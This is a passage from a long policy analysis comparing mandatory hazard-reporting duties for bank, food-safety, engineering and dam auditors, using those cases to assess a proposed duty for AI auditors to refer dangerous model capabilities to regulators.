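The evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. FinCEN's fines for failures to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose quickly. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the FBI moved many agents from financial crime to terrorism after September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions on its own.

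Better data from Italy, however, provide good evidence that pressure to report does not always produce noise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections, using records of the number and quality of their reports. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Italian banks may have been reporting too little before, in which case more pressure would help under Takáts's model too. The study can't show at what point the pressure becomes excessive.

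### When a reporter reports and when it should

A simple formula covers the reporter's side of the problem. Let *c* be what a report costs the reporter, *p* the probability that the danger is real, and *F* the penalty it expects if the danger is real and it has said nothing. Silence costs *p* × *F* on average, so a reporter who cares only about its own costs will report when

*p* × *F* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *F*.

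Takáts's upper limit on fines comes from the same comparison, adjusted for the chance of getting caught. For a bank, *c* is small because FinCEN estimated that each report takes between half an hour and three hours, and American law stops the customer from suing over the report. An AI auditor's *c* could include a lawsuit and the loss of a client, and under the FRONTIER Act the auditor's *F* is mainly the value of its licence.

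Society has different costs. Let *H* be the harm, *a* the chance that an official who receives the report can avert it, and *K* the cost of a false alarm, including officials' time and any disruption to the client. A report is worth making when

*p* × *H* × *a* > *K*, or *p* > *K* / (*a* × *H*).

Nothing in the reporter's formula depends on *H*, *a* or *K*, so the two thresholds will match only if lawmakers choose the penalty well.

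Now suppose that AI auditors make 2,222 worrying findings in ten years. Two of them have a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe if nobody acts, 20 have a 1% chance, 200 have a 0.1% chance and 2,000 have a 0.01% chance. Each group contains 0.2 real dangers on average. A referral costs the auditor $100,000. These numbers are invented, and the probabilities are set high to keep the arithmetic easy.

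The table assumes that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, that officials who examine a real danger avert it half the time, and that a false alarm costs $25 million. The last column also assumes that officials have enough specialists to examine only 50 referrals in the ten years and must pick them at random.

| Expected penalty for silence | Auditors refer if the risk exceeds | Referrals | Real dangers among them | Share that are real | Catastrophes averted, all examined | Catastrophes averted, 50 examined |
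|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 5% | 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $20 million | 0.5% | 22 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $200 million | 0.05% | 222 | 0.6 | 0.27% | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| $2 billion | 0.005% | 2,222 | 0.8 | 0.04% | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Each increase in the penalty produces more referrals, and a smaller share of them are real. If officials can examine every referral, though, the right threshold is only 0.05%, which is $25 million divided by half of $100 billion. The best penalty is therefore $200 million, even though more than 99% of the referrals it produces are false alarms. Going from 22 referrals to 222 costs an extra $5 billion and saves $10 billion on average. The next 2,000 also save $10 billion but cost $50 billion. A regulator who judged the system by its share of true reports would consider the $200 million penalty a failure.

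The last column shows Takáts's problem in a different form. If officials can examine only 50 referrals, raising the penalty from $20 million to $200 million cuts the number of catastrophes averted by about two thirds, because officials can't tell a 10% danger from a 0.1% one. If each referral stated the auditor's estimate and officials started with the highest, the 222 referrals would avert 0.21 catastrophes, slightly more than the 22 referrals did. Better reports would solve most of the problem without a change in the penalty.

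The low threshold also depends on a false alarm costing only $25 million, which might pay for a team of specialists and a few days of restrictions. If every referral led to a six-week suspension that cost $5 billion, the right threshold would be 10%, and hardly anything in the example would justify a referral. So the law can reasonably require much more certainty for an emergency order than for a referral.

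Takáts's advice to lower fines as the harm grows is hard to apply to AI audits. It depends on the government looking harder for unreported laundering when the harm is greater. The Commerce Department would have few ways to find a dangerous capability that an auditor didn't report, so the auditor's chance of getting caught might not rise with the danger.

### Whether a few auditors could flood an authority

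Supporters of an AI referral duty have a good reply to the comparison with banks, which is that the duty would produce far fewer reports. About 335,000 firms and other filers send reports to FinCEN, and they monitor an enormous number of transactions. The FRONTIER Act's duty would apply to a handful of auditors at about five companies. Even if the auditors at each company made a referral every week, the department would get about 260 a year, while FinCEN gets more than 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day.

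A small system can also avoid the condition that causes most of the harm in Takáts's model. A referral about an AI model can include the test results and the auditor's reasoning, and an official can phone the auditor with questions. The official will soon learn which auditors raise alarms too easily. In Britain, by contrast, people who file suspicious activity reports get no routine updates on them, according to the National Crime Agency, so they have little chance to learn which suspicions were worth reporting.

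The reply addresses the number of reports better than the work each one creates. An analyst can search millions of bank reports by name, but checking a claim about a pathogen may occupy scarce specialists for days. Two hundred and sixty referrals a year could overwhelm an office with a small staff and no new money. Even if the total is small, officials who have investigated 20 alarms from the same few auditors and found nothing may take the next one less seriously.

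Under-reporting seems a more likely problem with AI auditors than over-reporting. Losing a client would matter far more to an auditor with five possible clients than to a bank with millions of customers. British accountants and lawyers are closer to the auditor's position, and they file very few reports, although they also see far fewer transactions than banks do. Paley, in *SAR struck*, calls the total volume of British reports "unwieldily high" but describes some sectors, including the "professional enablers" of crime, as "glaringly underrepresented".

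The formula supports the same warning. Suppose an audit firm is worth $20 million and a referral would cost it a $5 million contract. The firm can lose at most $20 million by staying silent, however large the fine, so it will refer only dangers with a probability above 25%. In the example, it would refer none of the 2,222 findings.

Lowering the cost of reporting can lead a firm that already stands to lose everything to refer more risks, which higher fines cannot do. If protection from lawsuits and from dismissal by the client reduced that cost to $10,000, the same firm would refer any risk with a probability above 0.05%, the socially right threshold in the example. To qualify for the protection, the firm would have to include its evidence and an estimate of the probability. Otherwise, the lower cost could produce reports with no detail, like the millions FinCEN already has.

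## Food safety auditors who must notify the FDA

An American law of 2011 requires certain food safety auditors to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) immediately of serious hazards. The food industry objected that companies might prefer auditors without this duty, or no audit at all. The law closely resembles the AI clause, but it is a poor test of the objection because companies would have had little reason to join the law's audit programme even without the duty to notify.

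### High scores before two deadly outbreaks

In March 2008 Eugene Hatfield, an auditor for the American Institute of Baking (AIB), rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The plant scored 910 out of 1,000, according to Food Engineering. Federal investigators later found salmonella throughout the plant, which had been shipping contaminated peanuts for at least nine months. By March 2009 the outbreak had apparently killed nine people and sickened an estimated 22,500, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Marler Clark as *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009).

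Hatfield was inspecting the plant for Kellogg and other buyers, but the Peanut Corporation paid for the audit and knew when he was coming. He had less than a day to do the inspection. He specialized in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were prone to salmonella, and his instructions did not require him to test for it. He checked that the plant had a testing system but apparently did not ask for the results, which showed salmonella as early as June 2007.

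The payment arrangement does not fully explain the failure. A month later another auditor, NSF Cook & Thurber, gave the plant 91 out of 100, though an insurance company paid for that audit. State inspectors also found only minor problems. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that Nestlé did better with its own audits of Peanut Corporation plants in 2002 and 2006, after which it rejected the company as a supplier.

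In July 2011 Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, scored 96% in a private audit, up from 95% the year before. Weeks later its melons caused a listeria outbreak. The official count in January 2012 was 146 cases and 30 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). The auditors came from Bio Food Safety, a subcontractor of the auditor Primus Labs, and checked the farm only against basic industry standards. Farms lost no points for ignoring FDA guidance. Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, told a House committee that "guidelines are opinions" whereas regulations are law.

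The 2011 auditor noted that the farm put no antimicrobial, such as chlorine, in its wash water. The FDA later named this as a probable cause of the contamination. It also blamed the farm's washing equipment, which had previously processed potatoes and which the farm had bought partly on Walzel's advice.

A duty to notify would probably not have helped at Blakely, since Hatfield did not know about the salmonella. At Jensen Farms the auditor saw one of the probable causes, but he gave the farm a score of 96%, so he apparently did not consider it dangerous. Both cases were mainly failures to recognise a hazard, and a duty to report hazards does not correct that.

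### What the auditor must report

In 2009, private food inspectors did not have to tell the government about problems they found, according to HeraldNet's *Food industry safety inspections challenged* (2009). After the peanut outbreak, AIB declined to discuss its Blakely inspections, citing confidentiality agreements, according to Baking Business' *Munyon AIB inspections boost food safety*.

Congress created the duty in the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011, between the two outbreaks. Under the act, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit auditors to inspect and certify food suppliers. The programme covers only foreign suppliers that choose to take part, so it would not have applied to Blakely or Jensen Farms.

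The U.S. Code requires auditors to notify the FDA of any condition that "could cause or contribute to a serious risk" to people's health. The auditor does not have to find that the supplier has broken a law or that anyone is likely to fall ill.

The detailed regulations, in eCFR's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies To Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015), require an inspector who discovers such a condition to tell the audit firm immediately, and the firm must immediately notify the FDA. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the deadline starts only when the auditor "determines" that the danger exists. The notice to the FDA need only identify the site and describe the condition. The full report of an audit for certification can follow up to 45 days after the audit.

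The auditor must tell the client immediately after telling the FDA, or at the same time where this is "feasible and reliable". The client can therefore start fixing the problem promptly but cannot stop the auditor from notifying the FDA.

The regulations address confidentiality before the audit begins by requiring the auditor to make sure it has the authority, by contract or otherwise, to notify the FDA. A client that agreed to this in advance would struggle to argue that the notice breached the contract, although the statute gives the auditor no express immunity from other claims.

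An auditor that fails to notify the FDA risks losing its accreditation, which the FDA must withdraw if it finds the auditor no longer complies with the rules. The FDA must also withdraw accreditation if food or a facility that the auditor certified is linked to a serious outbreak, unless an investigation shows that the certification was justified. It is a federal crime for an auditor to lie to the FDA, or for a client's employee to lie to the auditor.

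The duty covers consultative audits as well as the regulatory audits that lead to a certificate. A consultative audit prepares the client for a regulatory one. Its report stays between the auditor and the client, and the FDA can see it only in limited circumstances. However, an auditor who finds a serious hazard during a consultative audit must notify the FDA immediately.

### The industry's objections

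The food industry resisted the duty to notify the FDA before Congress adopted it. According to Food Safety News' *Third Party Auditors Getting Accreditation if Not Respect* (2011), companies worried about due process, and a veteran auditor thought the duty might make audit results "more biased in the long run". Auditors may become reluctant to make a serious finding if they know they must report it to the government.

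Commenters raised the same worries when FDA wrote its regulations. *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies To Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015), the notice announcing the final rule, records their comments and the agency's answers.

| Objection | The FDA's answer |
|---|---|
| Foreign companies will switch to unaccredited auditors, who are less likely to be qualified or independent | The duty applies only to audits that the client requests under the programme |
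| Congress did not mean to include consultative audits | The statute applies "at any time during an audit" and names both kinds |
| Notices from consultative audits could bury the most serious risks | A narrower definition of consultative audits should reduce this problem |
| Only a risk of serious illness or death should count, because auditors can recognise it more easily | Congress chose different wording, which covers more |
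| A plant that destroys contaminated food before it leaves should be exempt | The statute has no such exception, and the information helps the FDA oversee the programme |
| Companies already report contaminated food themselves | Some suppliers, such as farms, do not have to |
| The client should hear at the same time as the FDA | Agreed, where feasible and reliable |

The proposed definition of a consultative audit could have covered much of the advice and troubleshooting that food companies buy from auditors. The final rule limits it to preparation for a regulatory audit, and the client must declare in advance which of the two it wants. All other audits are exempt from the notification duty, even if an accredited auditor carries them out. A plant that fears notification can therefore hire the same auditor for an audit outside the programme.

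This protects the ordinary work that commenters worried about, but it also largely concedes their point. The FDA let companies decide when the duty applies, which kept them from avoiding it. The agency had little choice, since the statute covers only suppliers that choose to be audited. The FDA rejected a request to make the audits mandatory for all foreign food facilities.

### How many companies joined

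In 2015, the FDA forecast participation under three scenarios, ranging from about 1,200 facilities to about 6,200. Even the highest forecast was only about 3% of the more than 200,000 foreign facilities that were shipping food to the United States in 2009.

The programme's first auditor, Perry Johnson Registrars Food Safety, gained accreditation in August 2018 (Food Safety Magazine, *First Certification Body Accredited Under FDA's Third-Party Program*), nearly three years after the final rule. The FDA may also accredit auditors itself in some circumstances, but it had not done so by July 2025, when it published its fees for the following year in the Federal Register (2025).

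The programme was still running, and still voluntary, in July 2026, when FDA (2026) announced new fees without giving participation figures. The agency lists accredited bodies in a registry on its page *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program*, and each auditor must list on its own website the facilities it has certified. But there appears to be no public total of certified facilities or of notifications.

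Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the duty has ever led an auditor to warn the FDA, let alone whether a warning prevented an illness. Section 10A is much easier to judge because GAO counted and traced the reports made under it.

### Whether the duty kept companies away

A company gets little from joining this programme. A certificate has two main uses. It helps an importer qualify for faster entry of its food under a separate voluntary programme, which charges its own fee. It can also satisfy the FDA when the agency demands certification for a risky food, but so can a certificate from a foreign government body designated by the FDA. Food Safety Magazine points out that the FDA's general rules on checking suppliers do not require auditors accredited under this programme. Most companies can therefore meet their obligations with an ordinary private audit.

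Cost is a smaller obstacle for auditors than for their clients. An accredited auditor paid the FDA $3,122 for fiscal year 2026, which is not much for a firm with many customers. The FDA estimated in 2015 that the programme would cost each facility between $227 and $2,569, with the higher figure applying to facilities whose auditors had no accreditation under any other programme. The higher figure is a lot for a company used to the cheapest private audits, which cost about $1,000 in 2009.

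Other conditions could deter companies. Audits must be unannounced, and the FDA may send its own staff to watch. The auditor must send the FDA a report of every regulatory audit, even if the facility fails.

This last requirement limits how much the duty to notify can explain. A plant that orders a regulatory audit knows that the FDA will read about any serious deficiency within 45 days. The duty only means that the FDA hears sooner, perhaps before the plant has fixed the problem. The duty matters more in a consultative audit, because the FDA would not normally see the report. But a plant can avoid that risk by having a practice audit outside the programme, then applying for a certificate.

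A simple calculation shows how the causes interact. Let *V* be the yearly value of a certificate to a plant, *C* the ordinary cost of getting it, *q* the chance that the auditor finds something notifiable, and *L* the extra loss if the FDA hears about it immediately. The plant gains from joining if

*V* > *C* + *q* × *L*.

Suppose that *C* is $2,500 and *L* is $250,000 (both numbers are invented). If the certificate is worth $2,000, no plant joins, with or without the duty. If it is worth $5,000, plants join only if *q* is below 1%, so the duty keeps out the more dangerous plants, the ones an official would most want audited. If it is worth $50,000, plants join as long as *q* is below 19%.

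For many food companies, the programme probably resembles the $2,000 case, so its slow start is weak evidence that a duty to notify drives clients away. The objection is still plausible, and the $5,000 case shows why counting participants could understate the harm. To measure the effect, the FDA would need to compare similar plants audited with and without the duty, with the same fees and benefits.

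### What changes when audits are compulsory

If every plant must have an audit that carries the duty to notify the FDA, the most dangerous plants cannot opt out, however little they value a certificate. The FRONTIER Act would put the largest AI developers in the same position. But a client that cannot avoid an audit may still be able to weaken it.

Kellogg required the Peanut Corporation to be audited every year, which made the audit close to compulsory. AIB's auditor, Hatfield, had first won the work by approaching the plant's managers, so AIB had reason to keep them happy. When he asked for more than the one day allotted, the Peanut Corporation agreed to pay for extra time, but only in future audits. He apparently never asked to see the company's salmonella results, so it did not have to hide them.

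When every auditor has a duty to report, a client can't hire one who may lawfully stay silent, but it can still choose one who is less thorough. The duty may even make such an auditor more attractive, because auditors must now report serious findings directly to the government.

The FDA's programme has several safeguards against this that would also suit compulsory audits:

- The auditor arrives unannounced within a 30-day period and must have access to all relevant records and areas. An ordinary private auditor cannot demand specific documents, according to Quality Assurance Magazine.
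- The client pays only after the auditor has completed the report or issued the certificate, whichever is later.
- An inspector normally cannot carry out a regulatory audit at a plant that he or she has audited in the previous 13 months.
- Inspectors must be employees or direct contractors of the accredited firm. The FDA excluded subcontractors after commenters cited the cantaloupe case.
- The auditor must not advise the client on how to correct a deficiency, as Walzel did at Jensen Farms.

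However, the client still chooses the audit firm and defines the scope of the audit. A plant could leave out its most worrying production line, and the auditor might never see it. To prevent this, a regulator could set the scope and, as in the Gujarat experiment, assign the auditor.

Access to records also helps little if the client avoids creating them. Robert LaBudde, a food safety consultant, told the New York Times about a sausage plant that had hired him to identify the bacteria in its meat. The owner refused to complete the testing, even though LaBudde warned that the sausages could be killing older people. A duty to notify could make this worse, because a company may decline to run a test if its auditor would have to report the result. The FDA's regulations partly address this by letting the agency require sampling during an audit, so the client does not decide alone whether to test.

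## Engineering inspectors: cranes, boilers, factories and the Brumadinho dam

American food auditors must report anything that could contribute to a serious health risk. Engineers who inspect machines and buildings usually apply a narrower test, imminent danger. In Britain, inspectors use their own judgment to decide whether a crane or boiler is that dangerous. In Bangladesh, engineers who checked garment factories after the Rana Plaza disaster calculated a safety margin and referred the worst buildings to a government panel. The engineers who certified Brazil's Brumadinho dam had also calculated a poor safety margin, but they had no duty to tell the government, and 270 people died when the dam collapsed.

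### Cranes and boilers in Britain

The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 (LOLER) require British employers to have cranes, lifts and fork-lift trucks thoroughly examined, normally once or twice a year. The examiner often works for an outside firm. Under regulation 10, she must immediately tell the employer about any defect that in her opinion is or could become a danger. If she thinks the defect involves "an existing or imminent risk of serious personal injury", she must also send her written report to the enforcing authority as soon as practicable.

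The test sounds stricter for boilers and other equipment under pressure. *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* (2000) require an examiner to report a system that she believes "will give rise to imminent danger" unless it is repaired or operated differently. She must immediately give the user a written report specifying the repairs or changes, and she must report to the authority within 14 days of the end of the examination.

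The examiner's notice legally bars the user from running the boiler until the repairs are done, and the same applies to a dangerous crane. Fourteen days would be far too long if officials had to stop the machine themselves. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* that authorities "may follow up" reports to check that employers are managing the risk. The copy sent to the authority therefore makes the notice harder for the employer to ignore. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer could keep running its model until the Secretary of Commerce ordered otherwise.

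An automatic stop is easier to accept for a crane than for an AI model, because a mistaken stop might set a building site back a few days, whereas shutting down a widely used model by mistake could disrupt thousands of businesses.

LOLER, like the AI bill's definition, applies "imminent" to the risk rather than the injury. Read literally, the wording could cover a crane that might hurt somebody in three years. Inspectors use a more practical test. According to HSM's *Reminder to report serious defects* (2025), a trade magazine article, the duty covers any defect where a failure could seriously injure someone if the equipment were used again in its current condition. Examples include structural damage to a fork-lift truck's mast and excessive wear on its forks. An inspector can judge whether a worn fork is fit for another lift without predicting when it will break.

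An AI auditor could similarly judge whether a model is safe to keep running in its present state, without having to guess when somebody might use it in an attack.

A test based on opinion is weak because an inspector who stays silent can always claim that she did not think the danger was imminent. This is less of a problem in crane inspection because HSE describes industry-standard procedures and criteria for most common equipment, so another engineer can measure the same fork and judge whether the opinion was reasonable. AI evaluators have few settled criteria of this kind.

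Inspectors find many serious defects. Zurich Engineering's *Lifts and lifting equipment*, a leaflet from an inspection firm, gives industry figures for a six-month period in which 9% of 3,618 mobile cranes and 4.4% of 180,320 fork-lift trucks had defects that could lead to serious injuries. That is about 8,300 machines, though some of the defects presumably did not pose an imminent risk. The regulations do not require anyone to publish the number of reports or what officials did with them, so it is unclear from these figures how often inspectors met their duty to report.

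Some inspectors seem not to have known the duty well. CFTS, an accreditation body for fork-lift examinations, reminded its members of it in January 2025, soon after HSE had restated it. Finding the right recipient can also be difficult. Reports go to HSE for industrial workplaces and to local authorities for most others, according to HSE's *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 (LOLER)*. In March 2025, when the duty was more than 26 years old, someone made a freedom of information request to ask which department received these reports and at what email address (Pembrokeshire County Council, *Serious Defects in Lifting Equipment*, 2025).

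The rules let an employer use its own staff as examiners if those staff are sufficiently independent, but HSE advises against using the person who does the routine maintenance, since they would be judging their own work. For pressure systems, HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* adds that an in-house examiner must have enough authority to stop the equipment. An AI company's own safety evaluators rarely have such a legal guarantee.

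The government recently looked for rules to cut and kept both sets of regulations. In late 2025, HSE asked businesses whether the rules were still fit for purpose. HSE's *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulation (LOLER) Call for Evidence (CfE)* (2025) and *Pressure Safety Systems Regulations (PSSR) Call for Evidence (CfE)* (2025) reported in September 2026 that the answers did not show that reform would reduce burdens without undermining safety. This suggests that businesses can tolerate the duty, but it doesn't show how many injuries the duty prevents.

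### From Rana Plaza to the Bangladesh Accord

On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. The owner called in an engineer. That night the engineer said on television that he had told the owner to evacuate, according to Al Arabiya's *Bangladeshi engineer arrested in building collapse* (2013). Dawn reports that the police ordered an evacuation, but the order was ignored. The owner and factory managers made people work the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 of them.

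The engineer had warned the owner and the public, and the authorities knew of the danger a day in advance, so a referral duty would have added little. The police later arrested the engineer for negligence because he had allegedly helped the owner add three illegal floors to the building.

Clothing brands and two global trade unions responded in May 2013 with the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a contract enforceable through arbitration and the courts. The brands paid for the inspections, each contributing up to $500,000 a year. A committee with equal numbers from brands and unions, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), appointed the chief safety inspector, so the factory owners neither chose nor paid the inspector. The committee could interfere with the inspector's work only if it had clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence.

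The inspector had two weeks to write a report and then had to publish it within a period set by the committee, up to a maximum of six weeks. If the inspector thought there was "a severe and imminent danger to worker safety", the inspector had to immediately tell the factory's managers, its safety committee, any union representatives at the factory, the steering committee and the unions that had signed the Accord. The list includes the people in danger but not the government. Workers also gained the right to refuse to enter a building that they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay.

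### How engineers measured the danger

Bangladesh's government, the Accord and the Alliance, a parallel programme run by American retailers, agreed on a common way to assess buildings. The Daily Star's *Building Vulnerability Assessment Process in Bangladesh* describes how engineers looked for cracks, checked the drawings and picked out the most important columns. For each one they calculated a factor of safety, roughly the load the column can bear divided by the load it actually carries. The formula for a column's strength was

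*P* = 0.8 × 0.7 × [0.85 × *f* × (*A* − *S*) + *y* × *S*],

where *A* is the area of the column's cross-section, *S* the area of the steel bars in it, *f* the strength of the concrete and *y* the strength of the steel.

A column 300 mm square, made of the weaker crushed-brick concrete common in Bangladesh, can carry about 75 tonnes under the engineers' standard assumptions for an older building (14.1 megapascals for the concrete, 276 for the steel, and steel making up 1% of the column). If each floor adds 10 tonnes, an invented figure, the column's factor of safety is 1.5 with five floors, 1.25 with six and 0.94 with eight. This example shows why illegal extra storeys are so dangerous.

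Even at 0.94 the column might stand for years, because the 0.8 and 0.7 in the formula are meant to understate its strength. An engineer can tell from the number that the margin has gone, but can't use it to predict when the building will fall.

It also depends on assumptions about the strength of the concrete. By February 2015 a university laboratory in Dhaka had tested 4,552 concrete samples from 825 factory buildings. The brick concrete averaged 19.3 megapascals, above the 14.1 that engineers had assumed, but the strengths varied so much that perhaps a quarter of the samples fell below 14.1.

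The Alliance treated a factor well below 1.25 as critical. The Financial Express' *Hameem Group unit asked to shut for structural flaws* (2014) describes a Dhaka factory with a factor in this range, where columns were overstressed and one had cracks. The government's review panel told the owner to close the top six floors at once and evacuate the rest within six weeks. A two-stage order like this reduces the load quickly while leaving some time to move people and machines. An emergency order for an AI model could similarly block the most dangerous use first.

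### What the review panel did

The Accord's inspectors could not close a factory. All three programmes agreed that only the government would decide on closure, according to the ILO's *Towards safer working conditions in the Bangladesh ready-made garment sector* (2017). When engineers found a building unsafe to occupy, they referred the case to a review panel chaired by the government's chief factory inspector. The panel's members visited the site and examined the evidence. *Safety in Garment Industry, Five Years After Rana Plaza* (2018), a symposium volume edited by Wiersma, Ansary and Ahsan, gives the panel's results up to December 2017.

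| Who inspected | Factories referred | Closed | Partly closed | Allowed to operate | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | 47 | 26 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Alliance | 56 | 8 | 12 | 31 | 5 |
| Government programme | 42 | 3 | 16 | 23 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 37 | 36 | 66 | 6 |

The three programmes had inspected 3,632 factories by the end of 2015, and engineers had referred only about 4% of them to the panel. Half of the referrals led to full or partial closure, and the factories that stayed open received recommendations. A far smaller share of banks' suspicious activity reports leads to action. The engineers identified a specific building and provided calculations that another engineer could check, and the panel could inspect the columns itself.

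The Accord's referrals led to complete closure much more often than the others did. Its engineers may have referred only the worst buildings, or pressed harder for closure. But *19 garment factories shut by Accord*, in The Daily Star, reports that only 19 of the 31 factories the Accord had recommended closing had shut. The panel let seven operate partially and five fully after the owners made immediate corrections. The chief factory inspector said the panel allowed work to continue where there were "not so big problems".

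A closure order also had to be enforced, as Rana Plaza had shown. In June 2014 the government ordered Newtech Apparels, a factory in Chittagong, to evacuate every floor above the ground floor because the building's columns were severely overstressed. Bangladesh Business News' *Accord identifies “critical findings” on Newtech Apparels* (2014) reports that Accord engineers went back in July and found people still working on the third, fourth and fifth floors. They were still there in August. The Accord told the chief factory inspector, who filed a case against the company. It also informed the brands and published a warning.

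The engineers' return visits uncovered the violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI auditor's duty ends with the referral, so she does not have to check whether the developer obeys the resulting order. The brands in the Accord could also stop buying from a factory that refused to cooperate, whereas an AI developer's largest customers have no comparable agreement to stop using a dangerous model.

### Who paid the workers

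People who depend on a factory for wages may not want an inspector to close it. The Accord required brands to make their suppliers keep workers employed and paid for up to six months while a factory was closed for renovation. A supplier that refused could eventually lose the brand's business. Factory owners therefore had to pay these wages, but they didn't always do so.

Softex, which supplied the French supermarket chain Auchan, sacked 3,500 people after inspectors asked it to evacuate. The Independent's *Demands for safer factories behind thousands of job losses in Bangladesh* reports that they received no compensation, and neither did the 2,500 workers at a neighbouring factory that closed temporarily. Softex's chief executive admitted this was unfair and promised to try to pay three months' wages. At another closed factory, Liberty Fashion Wears, workers' outstanding wages and severance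 pay were still unresolved in March 2014, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Units of Liberty Fashion Wears closed*.

The Alliance offered displaced workers up to four months' compensation. By the time of The Daily Star's count, it and factory owners had together paid wages to more than 1,000 of them. Sharing the payment was probably more reliable than leaving it to an owner who had just lost the factory's income. The Accord's successor agreement, International Accord's *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement* (2023), still makes the supplier pay but expressly covers closures for safety reasons as well as renovation.

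The programme appears to have removed some extreme dangers. In Maquila Solidarity Network's *Accord witness signatory progress April 24*, the labour groups that witnessed the agreement counted 32 buildings at risk of catastrophic structural failure, all of which were closed or quickly repaired. The groups think this "may well have prevented another Rana Plaza". They campaigned for the Accord, so they are hardly neutral, and nobody can know which buildings would have fallen. But the claim is plausible because engineers had calculated the danger in each one.

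The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, has since taken over the inspections. Its board has six members each from the brands, the unions and the manufacturers, according to the International Accord, so factory owners help to govern the body that inspects them. In Clean Clothes Campaign's memo *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), three labour groups warned the brands that the safety gains were under threat. They credited those gains to a design that kept the short-term interests of owners and brands from guiding the programme.

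### What the engineers knew at Brumadinho

The Brazilian mining company Vale stored waste from an iron mine near Brumadinho behind an 86-metre dam. Its builders had raised it in stages, setting each new level partly on the waste already there. Wet mining waste can hold firm for decades and then suddenly flow like a liquid. The dam collapsed this way at lunchtime on 25 January 2019. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people, or 272 by the families' count, which includes two unborn babies.

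A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018, although its engineers had serious doubts. In May, one of them told colleagues in an email, which investigators later obtained, that the dam would probably fail the liquefaction analysis. If it failed, he wrote, the firm strictly speaking could not sign the declaration, and the mine would have to stop work. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway.

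The analysis gave a factor of safety of 1.09, meaning the dam's estimated strength exceeded the load on it by only 9%. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD accepted 1.05 as sufficient in its report, so the dam passed. Brazil's mining rules did not then set a minimum for this analysis, so the engineers could choose one that suited the client.

The same engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, and that he felt pressured by the question. Prosecutors also allege that Vale moved work away from two other consultancies, Potamos and Tractebel, which would not certify the dam on such figures, and that TÜV SÜD wanted to protect its other business with Vale. If the prosecutors are right, this is the competition between auditors that a referral duty is meant to weaken. Vale has said it relied on outside specialists, and TÜV SÜD denies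 legal responsibility for the collapse.

In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. The case then moved to the federal courts, where prosecutors renewed the charges in 2023. An appeals court removed Vale's former chief executive from the case in 2024, and prosecutors challenged that decision. A federal judge scheduled evidence hearings from February 2026 to May 2027, after which the court must decide whether to send the defendants to a jury. On that timetable, any jury verdict would come more than eight years after the collapse.

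In Germany, victims' families and two human rights organisations filed a criminal complaint in Munich in October 2019 over TÜV SÜD's role. The town of Brumadinho and relatives of the dead also sued the company there for damages. The court held its first hearing in September 2021, and more than 1,000 other claimants later joined the litigation.

### What Brazil required and what it changed

TÜV SÜD had no separate duty to warn the mining agency. The owner had to report emergencies and send the agency a declaration of stability, signed by an engineer, twice a year. An owner without a valid declaration had to stop using the dam. The rule is strong in one respect, because an auditor can halt use of the dam by not signing. But the owner can look for another engineer who will sign, and the agency may never learn that anybody refused.

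The declarations became harder to get after the disaster. In April 2019 the agency suspended more than 50 dams whose owners had not shown them to be stable. Vale alone had more than a dozen structures whose declarations it could not renew. So many dams are unlikely to have weakened at once, and a better explanation is that engineers now feared prison more than losing a client.

Brazil banned dams of the Brumadinho type in 2019 and ordered owners to dismantle the existing ones. New rules set the minimum factor of safety for liquefaction at 1.3, so an auditor can no longer choose 1.05. A 2020 law raised the maximum fine to 1 billion reais and requires owners to notify the authorities immediately of any change in a dam's condition that could lead to an accident. These rules make it harder to certify a weak dam, but the duty to warn still rests mainly on owners.

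### Whether a referral duty would have saved lives

A duty to report "imminent" danger might well have failed at Brumadinho. The dam had stood for more than 40 years and had received no new waste since 2016. An expert panel investigated the collapse and found that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress beforehand, even in drone footage taken a week earlier. Vale's own risk study had put the chance of failure at about 1 in 5,000 a year, which was twice the level the company considered acceptable but which few engineers would call imminent.

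The risk still justified cheap precautions. If each life is valued at $5 million, a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of killing 270 people is an expected loss of $270,000 a year. That would not justify closing a large mine, but over the mine's remaining life it might well have justified moving the canteen. The 1-in-5,000 estimate was also probably too low for a dam with a safety margin of 9%.

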